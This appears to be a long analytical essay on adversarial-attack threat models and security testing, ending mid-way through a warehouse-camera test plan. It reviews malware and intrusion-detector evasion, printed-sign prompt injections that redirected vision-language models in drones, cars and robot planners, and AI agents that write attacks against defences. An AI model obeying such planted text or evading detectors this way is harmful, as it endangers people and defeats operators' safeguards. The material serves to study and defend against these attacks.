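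The conditions also apply to physical attacks. For the printed spectacle frames that fool face recognisers, Pierazzi and colleagues note that the available transformations are limited to printable colours. The wearer must stay recognisable to other people, and the frames must look ordinary. The attack did not fully meet the preprocessing condition because it depended on lighting and camera distance.

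They also prove that if no feature-space attack exists within the constraints on real objects, no problem-space attack exists either. Such a feature-space attack can exist without a problem-space attack, as the second row of the table shows, unless the attacker can change every feature to any permitted value, as someone who uploads a photograph can.

A feature-space search can rule out attacks only if it covers everything a real attacker could do. A search limited to a small norm budget seldom does, because it leaves out working programs whose features are far from the original's. It also includes records that no real traffic could produce.

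### Android apps that evade and still run

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack using a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps. The targets were DREBIN, a linear classifier based on features such as an app's permissions and web addresses, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attacker knew everything about both models. The attack produced an evasive version of every malicious app that the classifiers had detected, not counting apps that crashed the software used to alter them.

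Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but this gave no protection. One working piece of code adds many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Sec-SVM's developers used that number to measure robustness and overestimated it.

The evidence that the altered apps still worked is weaker. Pierazzi and colleagues argued that their additions could not affect an app's behaviour, and checked that the apps installed and started on an emulator. However, an app can start normally even if its malicious background service no longer runs. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) examined this attack and nine others, and concluded that many produce apps that fail to build or stop working. They rated the share of apps that still worked after Pierazzi's attack as low.

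An attack's success rate depends on which apps are counted and whether they must still work. Suppose an attacker alters 100 malicious apps, of which 60 build and start. All 60 evade the detector, but only 30 still do what their maker wanted. The success rate is 100% if it measures evasion among the apps that started, but 30% if it measures how many of the original 100 both evade the detector and still work as intended.

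Scano and colleagues built a stricter test that runs each app before and after the attack modifies it and compares its logs and its calls to Android's built-in functions. Their own attack still evaded four detectors at high rates under this test. It also cut detections roughly by half on VirusTotal, which runs files through many commercial scanners. The success rates reported earlier were therefore too high, but the threat to malware detectors is real.

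### Why intrusion detectors are harder to evade

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic and alerts its operators to attacks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026, first circulated in 2023) lists what an attacker would need to evade one. A feature-space attacker would have to write to the feature list inside the defender's system. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that someone with that much control does not need adversarial examples, and RAND argued much the same about intruders in military networks.

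If the attacker instead changes packets, she has to guess which features the detector uses. Some features describe the other machine's replies, which she doesn't control. Others depend on each other, so she can't lengthen a connection while shortening every gap between its packets. She also can't easily run a query attack, because only the detector's operators see its output.

elShehaby and Matrawy found three routes in the literature that are at least partly practical, and a catch in each. Random changes need no knowledge but can make traffic easier to detect. Attackers can try to infer the detector's decisions from signs such as response times, but these also vary with network load. A surrogate model avoids queries, but the study they examined gave the attacker half of the target's training data.

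They also tested whether daily retraining helps. They trained three detectors on a public set of recorded traffic, computed attacks with full access to each model, and ran the same attacks on the model as retrained one and two days later. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples. Their main figures are accuracies, but these mix missed attacks with false alarms, because they perturbed the harmless traffic as well. Under PGD, the convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 58.4%, yet it still caught 92% of the malicious flows. For evasion, the share of malicious flows detected is the better measure:

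| Malicious flows detected under PGD | Before the attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

An attack built on the old model and used against the retrained one is a transfer attack, with the old model as the surrogate. It still hid 10% to 14% of malicious flows from the retrained plain network, so retraining reduced the damage but did not end it. Surprisingly, all four of the linear model's scores returned to their values before the attack, to three decimal places, although much of the training data was the same. I would expect a linear model retrained on similar data to keep some of its weakness, so a tester should rule out a fault in the experiment before relying on that row.

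elShehaby and Matrawy chose the strongest attacker on purpose, reasoning that a defence which stops her should also stop weaker ones. That doesn't follow here, because retraining works by making her knowledge out of date. They concede that it would probably not affect random changes, which use no such knowledge.

### Attacks that change real traffic

Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) provide opposing evidence in *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*. Their attack changes only the timing of the attacker's own packets, sends no queries to the detector and needs no surrogate model. They tested it on recorded traffic from two industrial test networks, with 14 categories of malicious traffic and three kinds of classifier.

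The attack hid almost none of the distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) traffic in one data set. In the other, it hid up to 96% of the traffic labelled DDoS, which consisted of slow connections rather than floods. Some of that 96% comes from time windows that the attack left without packets, so the detector had no record to classify. Four checks for odd timing missed 84% of the altered traffic when the timing changes were smallest and 34% when they were largest.

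A rival attack that edited features directly did better in the one category where Ennaji and colleagues compare success rates, but it needed up to 328,870 queries per category. They also checked whether the altered records were consistent with the arithmetic of packets. Attacks that edited features without constraints produced inconsistent records roughly 44% to 67% of the time. The timing attack did so less often in some categories and about as often in others, even though Ennaji and colleagues recomputed its features from actual packets, which are always consistent. The check therefore seems to reject some possible traffic, so the figures for the other attacks are rough too.

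Ennaji and colleagues cite earlier attacks on traffic that also worked. One that changed only timing evaded three detectors 99.99% of the time on average, but it required a recording of normal traffic from the target's network. Another had a success rate of at least 64.2% against most of the classifiers it faced. These results show that it is possible to evade an intrusion detector with real packets. But the timing experiment altered recorded traffic, so it didn't test how the machine at the other end would react to the new timing.

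In *NetDiffuser*, Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) generate adversarial flows by changing only features that are relatively independent of the rest. They report up to 29.93% higher success than the attacks they compared with theirs. This choice of features makes broken identities less likely, but doesn't by itself show that the malicious traffic would still work as intended.

### A cheap defence against gradient attacks

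In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), elShehaby and Matrawy argue that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks on intrusion detectors may not be worthwhile, because such attacks are mostly impractical. One reason they give is that nobody has documented a real intruder using gradients. They tested about 2,200 neural network configurations, with one to five hidden layers, 12 to 123 features and three activation functions (the rules that turn each artificial neuron's input into its output).

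Small networks were harder to attack. The best configuration had one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for any negative input. When attacks could change each feature by up to half its standard deviation, they succeeded less than 30% of the time on this model, but more than half the time on networks with four or five layers and all the features, even after adversarial training. One-layer models with 30 features also trained in about 8 seconds, compared with 26 and 37 seconds for the deep ones without adversarial training.

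The comparison favours the small model in two ways. A budget of 0.5 per feature allows an L2 change of 2.7 across 30 features and 5.5 across 123, so the attacks on the large models were about twice as large. There was also no adversarially trained model of the same small size to show whether that training adds anything.

It is more worrying that they attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which ReLU's zero slopes hide the direction an attack should take. Athalye and colleagues broke most of the masked defences they tested by working around the misleading gradients, but all three attacks in this study follow the gradient. A random search such as Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would be a quick check. Until someone runs one, the safer arguments for small models are that they are fast and give an attacker fewer features to change.

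### Training on examples that could not exist

Realistic examples are slow to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 45 seconds to produce one working, altered Windows program, 22,650 times as long as PGD took to produce an unrealistic example. They therefore asked whether training on unrealistic examples, which are faster to generate, protects a model against realistic attacks. For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms.

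| Accuracy under the realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Botnet traffic (the Neris botnet) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For malware, quadrupling the number of unrealistic examples made no difference. Examples that obeyed every constraint the researchers specified didn't help either, and left accuracy at 75.75%.

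Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by the direction and size of each attack's changes. In the botnet data, PGD and the realistic attack changed the features in nearly the same direction, and both relied on the same feature, the bytes sent from one port. In the malware data, the directions differed and the realistic attack made far larger changes. Relative to the distance to the nearest harmless program, the average change was 42.26 for the realistic attack and 0.02 for PGD. The PGD examples may therefore have failed because their changes were tiny rather than because the examples were impossible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

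The perfect botnet scores come from botnet traffic alone, so a model that flagged everything would also score 100%. The measure used for clean traffic shows how well the model ranks malicious flows above harmless ones, but not how many harmless flows it flags. The realistic botnet attack modified features under constraints meant to guarantee that matching traffic exists, but it produced no packets.

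### Can the attacker produce the input?

HEART's first axis classes every attack on these detectors as "digital", whether it yields a working app or a row of numbers that no real input could match. It is more useful to ask whether the attacker can produce the input the model would receive. When that input comes through a sensor, this is the question of physical realisability.

| Change | Physical? | Can an outsider produce it? |
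|---|---|---|
| Printed sticker on a road sign | yes | yes, within the limits of printer and camera |
| Faint noise in an uploaded photo | no | yes |
| Faint noise in frames from a closed military camera | no | only after breaking into the network |
| Malicious app with added code | no | yes, if it still builds and works |
| Flow record with only the mean changed | no | no |

For an intrusion detector, a test plan should start by sorting the features into those the sender chooses, those calculated from other features, and those that depend on the other machine. In the toy record the sender chooses the packet count and the total, so the test program should vary these two and compute the mean, which then always equals the total divided by the count. This search is still in feature space, and its results should be labelled as such. Nassiri (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, describes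 such results as "model-space vulnerability" rather than as evidence of traffic that somebody could send.

If the search finds a weakness, the tester should build the actual program or traffic in a sandbox or isolated test network, check that it still works, extract its features again and run it through the whole detector, including any filtering. The report should count every failed build and every loss of function as a failed attack. If the operators retrain the detector, the tester should run the old examples on the new model to measure how useful outdated knowledge still is to an attacker, and compute new examples to measure the model's own robustness. Feature-space examples take little compute and can still be used in training, but only tests on a held-out set of working programs or real traffic can show whether they helped.

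## Printed words that mislead vision-language models

A word written on a piece of paper can be enough to change the output of a model that reads text in pictures. Anyone can write one, whereas building an evasive app that still works takes skill.

### A handwritten label and CLIP

In early 2021, OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that learned from images and their captions to measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers u, another turns the text into a list v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

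u · v / (|u| |v|).

To classify a photograph, a user writes a short description for each possible label, and the program picks the description with the highest score.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied what individual neurons in CLIP respond to. One responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and the researchers got CLIP to label a dog a piggy bank by activating this neuron. Photographs of handwritten text often fooled the model too. OpenAI named these typographic attacks and noted that they need "no more technology than pen and paper".

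People who experimented with CLIP soon found that better-worded descriptions prevented many of these errors. So the model may well have detected an apple with a piece of paper on it, but no description on the list fitted.

The weakness extends beyond CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) cites the SCAM benchmark, in which handwritten words lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percentage points on average. The drops ranged from under 3 points to over 66.

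### A household robot that fetches the sticker

Iranmanesh and Liu tested what such an error does to a simulated robot that finds a named object in a home and carries it somewhere else. They placed a sticker with the object's name on the robot's route. The robot's original detector does not respond to text, so they added CLIP to make the final decision. The robot accepted an object if its CLIP score was at least 0.28. Without stickers, wrong objects scored 0.17 to 0.25 and right ones 0.28 to 0.30. A sticker with the right name scores about as high as the object itself, so no cut-off can separate the two.

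Without an attack, the robot got at least as far as the final placement in only 59 of 1,199 scenarios, and the researchers used those 59 to test the sticker. With the sticker present, the robot took the wrong object in 40 of them (67.8%), picking up the sticker in 37 cases and a knife in front of it in the other three. The robot's software also stores labels in a map of the home, so a single wrong reading was enough to mislead it later, as with cars that remember road signs. In several runs, the robot returned for a sticker it had seen earlier.

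I would not read 67.8% as a risk estimate for household robots. The researchers call the viewing conditions uncontrolled, but they placed each sticker nearer than the real object, facing the robot's expected approach, and added the vulnerable component themselves.

### Signs for drones and cars

Newer vision-language models answer questions about pictures in ordinary sentences, and some experimental robots act on the answers. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) attacked two such models, the closed GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5, on three tasks. One drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, another had to find a particular police car, and a self-driving car had to choose its next manoeuvre. The attacker could place a readable sign in view, knew the operator's instructions to the model, and could query the model beforehand to choose the sign's wording and colours.

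This is how often the models gave the output the attacker wanted, on pictures that the researchers had not used to design the signs:

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Police car search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

The columns without a sign matter. InternVL often gave the wrong output anyway, so on the driving task the sign added only 18 points.

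The signs in the table existed only in image files. Burbano and colleagues then printed signs and photographed them with the camera of a small robot car whose way was blocked by another robot. GPT-4o ordered the car forward in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with one beside it. For InternVL the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. In one explanation, GPT-4o mentioned that the car could collide if it moved forward, and then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe. (The photographs without an attack had no sign at all. A sign with unrelated text would have been a better comparison.)

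*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot query the deployed system or see what its user asks, and who knows little more than the model's name. The attacker chooses the text offline and places it where the camera is likely to capture it. The paper reports success rates of 70% to 98% across ten models in simulation, and over 80% on a real ground vehicle.

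### Why some notes work and others don't

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, found lower success rates with notes that they had not optimised. They photographed a robot's workspace with toy fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and placed a printed note below the baskets. They then asked three models to plan where a piece of fruit should go. Across 20 notes, the attack succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on the open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly note with no instruction never caused the attacker's outcome. These are errors in plans, because the robot did not move.

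Notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels never worked, while notes written as if they had official authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on the two closed models, depending on the operator's command. More detailed commands didn't protect the models, and sometimes made the attack more successful. The attack's overall success rate on Gemini was 41.2% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule, compared with 21.3% when the operator only named the basket. Notes that gave a replacement sorting rule worked only when the command had stated a rule.

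Samarakoon and colleagues split the success rate into two factors, the chance that a model's explanation mentions the note and the chance that the attack succeeds if it does:

| Model | Mentions the note | Attack succeeds if mentioned | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

The paper interprets the first factor as attention to text and the second as deference to it. This is plausible, but the models had to give their decision before their explanation. A model may have processed a note, kept to its task and left the note out of its explanation, which would count as inattention. The 1,800 attack trials per model are also ten repeats each of only 180 combinations, at a setting that keeps randomness low, so the repeats add little independent evidence.

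They also tested three defences:

| Attack success with | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| A second check of the plan by the same model | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Masking all detected text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, but that task never required reading. Masking text would stop a robot from reading labels on medicine or warehouse shelves. The tests used the same 20 notes throughout, so nobody has tried an adaptive attack on these defences. Burbano and colleagues propose defences but don't test any. They reject switching off reading altogether because a car on a public road has to understand signs held up by road workers.

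For CLIP itself, Iranmanesh and Liu describe a defence called Dyslexify, which disables the few parts of the network that pass on information about text. It reduces typographic errors but doesn't eliminate them. (All the models in these experiments are now old by the field's standards, and newer ones may do better or worse.)

### What a pixel budget misses

A printed sign belongs in the same cell of the grid as the example of the man with the wig, because the attack is physical, no norm usefully measures the perturbation, and the attacker needs only black-box access, often with no queries.

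Measured by norms, a printed note that redirects a robot can be no larger a change than a blank sheet of paper. Suppose a colour photograph of a dark table is 800 by 800 pixels and every value is 0.3. A blank white sheet covering 80 by 80 pixels raises 19,200 values by 0.7, which is an L2 change of 97. If black lettering covers a tenth of the sheet, the L2 change falls to 93, because black is closer than white to the table's colour. L0, L-infinity and the size of the patch stay the same.

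Samarakoon and colleagues put every note in the same place, and the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the words. Conversely, Burbano and colleagues made a driving model take the same wrong turn with signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, although the lettering had little in common.

The sign's appearance still matters because the model has to read it. On the landing task with GPT-4o, well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time in plain colours and 72.8% in optimised colours. Poorly chosen words succeeded only 6.3% of the time, even in optimised colours. A tester should therefore vary colour, size and distance to find out when the model can read the sign, but a limit on any of these is a poor guide to how much harm a legible sign can do.

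An ordinary adversarial patch seems to need much more space than the signs. Burbano and colleagues computed one for the landing task with full access to a third model, LLaVA. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the picture and 40% when it covered 64%. The comparison is only rough because the model was different. Still, a tester who set a patch-size limit from these results would conclude that small patches are nearly harmless.

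A size limit is still useful for a proof, because a guarantee like PatchCleanser's covers anything inside a patch of the assumed size, including words. But a mask can also hide text that the robot needs, as with the speed limit signs.

### When there is no original image

The definition of an adversarial example assumes that somebody altered an original input, but a street with a sign in it is not an altered version of another input. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), which studies body-worn cameras, points out that misleading text may be in the surroundings by accident. A "turn left" sign is an instruction if a road worker holds it and an attack if a prankster does. The two photographs could be identical apart from the person, so no measure of the lettering can distinguish them. The system must take into account who may give it instructions and whether an instruction makes sense given what else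 is in view.

The correct answer can be unclear too. In the police car search, the attacker put police lettering on a civilian car. Many people would mistake such a car for a police car, at least from a distance, so this is partly ordinary forgery. The crowded roof is a clearer case, since a person would see the crowd regardless of the sign. I think testers should include accurate signs alongside misleading ones, because otherwise a model that ignores all signs would get a perfect score.

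### Full access to a close relative

An attacker who can only query a closed model may have full access to a related open-weight model, which she can use as a surrogate. Vassilev and colleagues warn that text strings optimised on open-weight models can transfer to closed ones.

Gradients may add little to attacks that use readable signs. Burbano and colleagues optimised signs with full access to InternVL and got essentially the same performance as with queries alone. Unlimited private trials probably help an attacker more, since she can test hundreds of signs before printing one.

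How much a related model helps an attacker depends on how similar it is to the target. Two of Samarakoon and colleagues' notes worked on GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen, with average success rates of 80% and 67%. Another succeeded 86% of the time on GPT-4o, 68% on Gemini and 2% on Qwen. A tester who used Qwen as a stand-in for the two closed models would have estimated a risk of 5%, when the actual figures were 27% and 29%. The access category would be more informative if it recorded both what the attacker can do with the target and the closest model she can download.

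### NIST's separate scheme for generative AI

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on generative AI separately from attacks on predictive AI, such as the classifiers and detectors in the earlier cases. Their generative list omits evasion, the heading for adversarial examples. They group generative attacks by what the attacker controls instead of by type of perturbation. The attacker may control the training data, the model, the queries, or the resources that the model reads while it works, such as documents and web pages. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who controls a resource plants instructions in it. This works because these models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

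A sign in front of a robot's camera fits this description well, although NIST's examples are digital. Under its scheme, a tester asks who can put text where the model will read it, which is a better question than how many pixels the text changes. The scheme also covers text that makes a robot's model reason for longer, the subject of *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), and classes it as an attack on availability even if the final answer is right. But the scheme doesn't account for distance, angle or lighting, so a tester who works with printed signs still needs the physical axis.

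Vassilev and colleagues consider current defences against prompt injection incomplete, and suggest that designers assume it can succeed and limit what the model can do. On the small robot car, a separate distance sensor that stops the motors would prevent the collision whatever words were on the sign, but it would not keep the drone from following the wrong car.

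## The dispute over which tests to run first

Few testers can run every test the earlier cases require, and researchers disagree about where to start. Some would start with the strongest attacker they can imagine, who knows the model, its weights and its defences, while others would start with the attackers a system is likely to face, who mostly rely on guesswork.

### The case for the worst case

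An operator can keep a model's weights secret, but an employee may leak them, an intruder may copy them, or an outsider may train a close imitation, and the operator may never find out. Cryptographers plan for such leaks by assuming that an attacker knows everything about a system except its key, a rule called Kerckhoffs's principle. A trained model has no key that its operator can change after a leak, and retraining may leave many of its weaknesses in place.

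Weak attacks also make a defence look better than it is. In 2019, Carlini, Athalye and others published a checklist for testing defences. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), they advised testers to adapt the attack to the defence, use a diverse set of attacks, and verify that each attack has converged. But *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that in 2020 Tramèr and others broke thirteen defences that had already been through adaptive evaluation. An operator who trusts a test that overstates a defence's strength may be worse off than one who has run no test and stays cautious.

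A strong test also covers many attackers, since a defence that withstands the best white-box attack withstands weaker ones that make the same kind of change. If a tester starts with today's typical attacker, the result may be out of date as soon as attackers improve, and a camera installed this year could still be in use ten years from now.

Recent work on AI agents supports the emphasis on adaptation, though less strongly than it first appears. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, AI attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on their first turn, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier responses. But an attacker who learned nothing and made 15 independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, would succeed at least once 14% of the time. A fairer comparison would give two attackers 15 tries each and let only one see the defender's responses.

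### The case for plausible attackers

Gilmer and others asked in 2018 what adversarial examples mean for real-world security, mainly in computer vision. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues returned to the question in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), with evidence from companies, including Meta and Norton, where some of them worked.

They describe how Facebook filters spam. The first layer looks for automated behaviour, which stops rapid series of queries. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for accounts that behave differently from those of ordinary users. The image and text classifiers that researchers usually attack come last. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer caught her, and the same post may get a different response next time. She therefore has to do more than fool the classifier, and she can't easily run a query attack on it.

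Their study of a phishing detector, the source of the cropped and blurred login pages in the grid of attacks, supports the same conclusion. Among the 100 evasive pages they found, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 16 left the name out, none of which requires a gradient. But the researchers looked only at pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, so their sample would leave out any attack that made the detector confident a phishing page was harmless. They also concede that nobody can tell for certain from a page how it was made. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

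They also question how researchers measure an attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest, participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page and detector:

| Final rank | Queries | How the team worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | two experts, who finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | not published |
| 3rd | 608 | one person, who finished on day 12 |
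| 4th | 9,982 | probably automated, with little human work |

The contest ranked the teams by number of queries, but the winners may well have spent the most working time, although their 42 days included time spent waiting to see what their rivals did. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% did not mention economics. Only three gave a cost in money, and none of those counted people's time. Only 20% included experiments on real systems.

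*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that black-box attacks are less effective against commercial cloud services than published success rates of over 95% suggest, and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the research.

Apruzzese and colleagues think it is appropriate for researchers to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and reasonable for a company with a limited budget to deal with more common threats first. Supporters of worst-case testing can accept much of this and still object that a gradient attack may be a good stand-in for a cruder one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes, keep the best and repeat, and assumes that her strategy would otherwise be much the same as that of a gradient attack. If so, testing with gradients finds the same weaknesses faster. The assumption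 is reasonable when she can alter a file and test it freely, but not when the system hides its responses.

### When robustness is worth its price

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put the economic argument into a formula. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, a robust one has accuracy A − z, and a share p of all inputs are attacks. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes errors on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worthwhile when

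p · A > z.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the robust model may lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it needs an accuracy of at least 94.05%. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build one. (They add that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their formula implies the opposite, because p · A grows with A.)

The conclusion depends on two assumptions that pull in opposite directions. Real robust models make more errors under attack than otherwise, which weakens the case for them. A successful attack may also cost far more than an ordinary error, which strengthens it. Let R be the robust model's accuracy under attack and k the cost of a successful attack relative to an ordinary error. The condition becomes

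k · p · R > (1 − p) · z.

For the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, z is 5.82 percentage points and R is 73.71%. If all errors do equal harm, using the model makes sense only when attacks make up more than 7.3% of inputs. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or one input in 1,300. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the harm can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan beyond the reach of the courts. An operator should therefore estimate k and p, even roughly, before deciding how much to spend on tests.

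### What practitioners report about access

How often could an attacker get what researchers assume? Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They asked what third parties, meaning anyone outside the company and its clients, could reach:

| What third parties can reach | Accessible | Not accessible |
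|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |
| The model's input, by sending queries | 39.5% | 48.1% |

Outsiders had what they needed for a white-box evasion attack in 4.1% of cases and for a black-box evasion attack in 34.6%. A quarter of participants gave outsiders no access at all.

These figures support the claim that research assumes attackers have more access than they usually do. But Grosse and colleagues also found that every threat model they examined occurs in practice, across six kinds of attack (poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, and two ways of extracting information about the training data). A rare threat model can still be the right one for a particular system, and testers usually know facts that help them choose, such as whether their company has published the model's weights.

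The researchers see another mismatch in the number of queries. Of 11 black-box evasion attacks in an earlier survey, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries (36.5%), allowed fewer than 100 (about 15.5%) or set no limit (also about 15.5%). The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million. About 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000, which is enough for nearly all the attacks in the survey.

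The share of systems open to white-box attack may also understate the risk. In the survey, 48.1% of participants said they fine-tune models from third parties. If such a model is public, it gives an attacker a close surrogate. The figures may also miss physical attacks, because an engineer answering a question about queries may not think of people who can give the model an input by putting an object in front of a camera. Grosse and colleagues warn that their survey covers only channels that practitioners know about, and that real threat levels may be higher.

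### AI agents that write attacks

Adaptive tests are thought to need rare expertise, which makes them expensive for defenders and unlikely from ordinary criminals. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether AI agents could supply that expertise. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers and 24 cleaner versions written as teaching exercises. An agent received the code of a defence and had to write a program that produced adversarial examples. The agent succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its original level.

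In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on the published code broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21%. In the July conference version, Carlini and colleagues reported 30% for Claude Opus 4 alone and 37% for several agents together. Together, those agents also broke 87% of the exercises. Coding agents have improved so much since then that these scores are best read as a lower limit.

The first version also records where the best agent got stuck:

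| Stage | Defences that reached it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| The agent runs the defence on an image and gets scores | 31 |
| It obtains usable gradients | 22 |
| An attack with one gradient step works | 13 |
| An attack with many steps works | 11 |

The agent could not run 20 of the defences, often because their code was complicated or outdated. A company that tests its own product starts with code that runs. The agent broke 35% of the 31 defences it could run and half of the 22 with usable gradients. The best agent's weakness was gradient masking, for which it never identified a correct remedy. Testers who use such an agent should therefore check for masking themselves and not treat the agent's failure as evidence of robustness.

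The attempts were also inexpensive, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. (The researchers caution that a success is not always a definitive break, because they may have run some defences with poor settings.)

*Claudini* (2026) goes further and has agents develop new attack methods against language models. Starting from a library of more than 30 published methods, the agents produced better ones, mostly by recombining and retuning those in the library. They did much worse without it. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum for testing any defence.

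This weakens an argument on each side. Defenders can no longer say that an adaptive test takes too much work, at least where the attack is digital and they have a working copy of the system. They also can't rely on attackers who lack expertise to keep guessing, since the same agents may help them. But an agent that writes good attacks can't give its user the target's weights or put a printed sticker inside a building. The limits on access and physical reach that Apruzzese and colleagues emphasise still apply, so testers should treat them as more important than limits on skill.

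### Physical access as a form of model access

The dispute is partly about what "access" means. Apruzzese and colleagues found that, besides disagreeing over training data, researchers often use "white-box" for attackers who know a model but perhaps nothing about the software around it. They would drop the box terms from threat models and instead state, for each component of the system, whether the attacker's knowledge is perfect, limited or zero, and whether she can read the component, change it or only send it inputs.

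*ATLAS* (2020, last revised in 2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, treats "AI Model Access" as one stage of an attack. This stage includes full knowledge of the model's internals, queries through a programming interface or a product, and access to the physical environment that supplies the model's data. It therefore combines physical realisability and access to the model, which HEART treats as separate axes.

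The merged heading makes it clear that a person standing in front of a camera already has some access to the model behind it, which the practitioners' survey may have missed. It is less useful if a tester treats the entries as alternatives. Someone who computes a sticker from leaked weights and then puts it on a parcel has both full access and physical access, and each requires a different safeguard. MITRE notes that an attacker may use different levels of access while preparing an attack and carrying it out, so a test plan based on ATLAS should record access once for each phase. The plan also needs a separate entry for perturbation type, because the heading doesn't cover the kind of change the attacker makes.

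### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Providers must, where appropriate, take measures against several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples and data poisoning. The article doesn't prescribe a particular test, mention perturbation norms or patches, or specify whether testers should assume an attacker who has the model's weights, so a provider could run either side's preferred tests first. Grosse and colleagues call the words "where appropriate" crucial, because their survey shows that not every threat model applies to every system.

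These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act postponed those for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). A warehouse camera would probably not be high-risk if it only counted parcels, but probably would be if it evaluated workers' performance.

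### A test plan for a warehouse camera

Suppose a logistics company has a camera above the exit gate of its warehouse. Software uses a detector to count the parcels on each pallet, and a light turns red if it counts more than the shipping list allows. Each pallet is in view for 15 frames, and the software counts a parcel if the detector finds it in at least three. The company fine-tuned a detector that anyone can download and that the supplier names in its brochure. The fine-tuned weights are on a computer that sits in a locked room and receives the video by cable. The most likely attacker is an employee who wants an extra parcel to leave uncounted.

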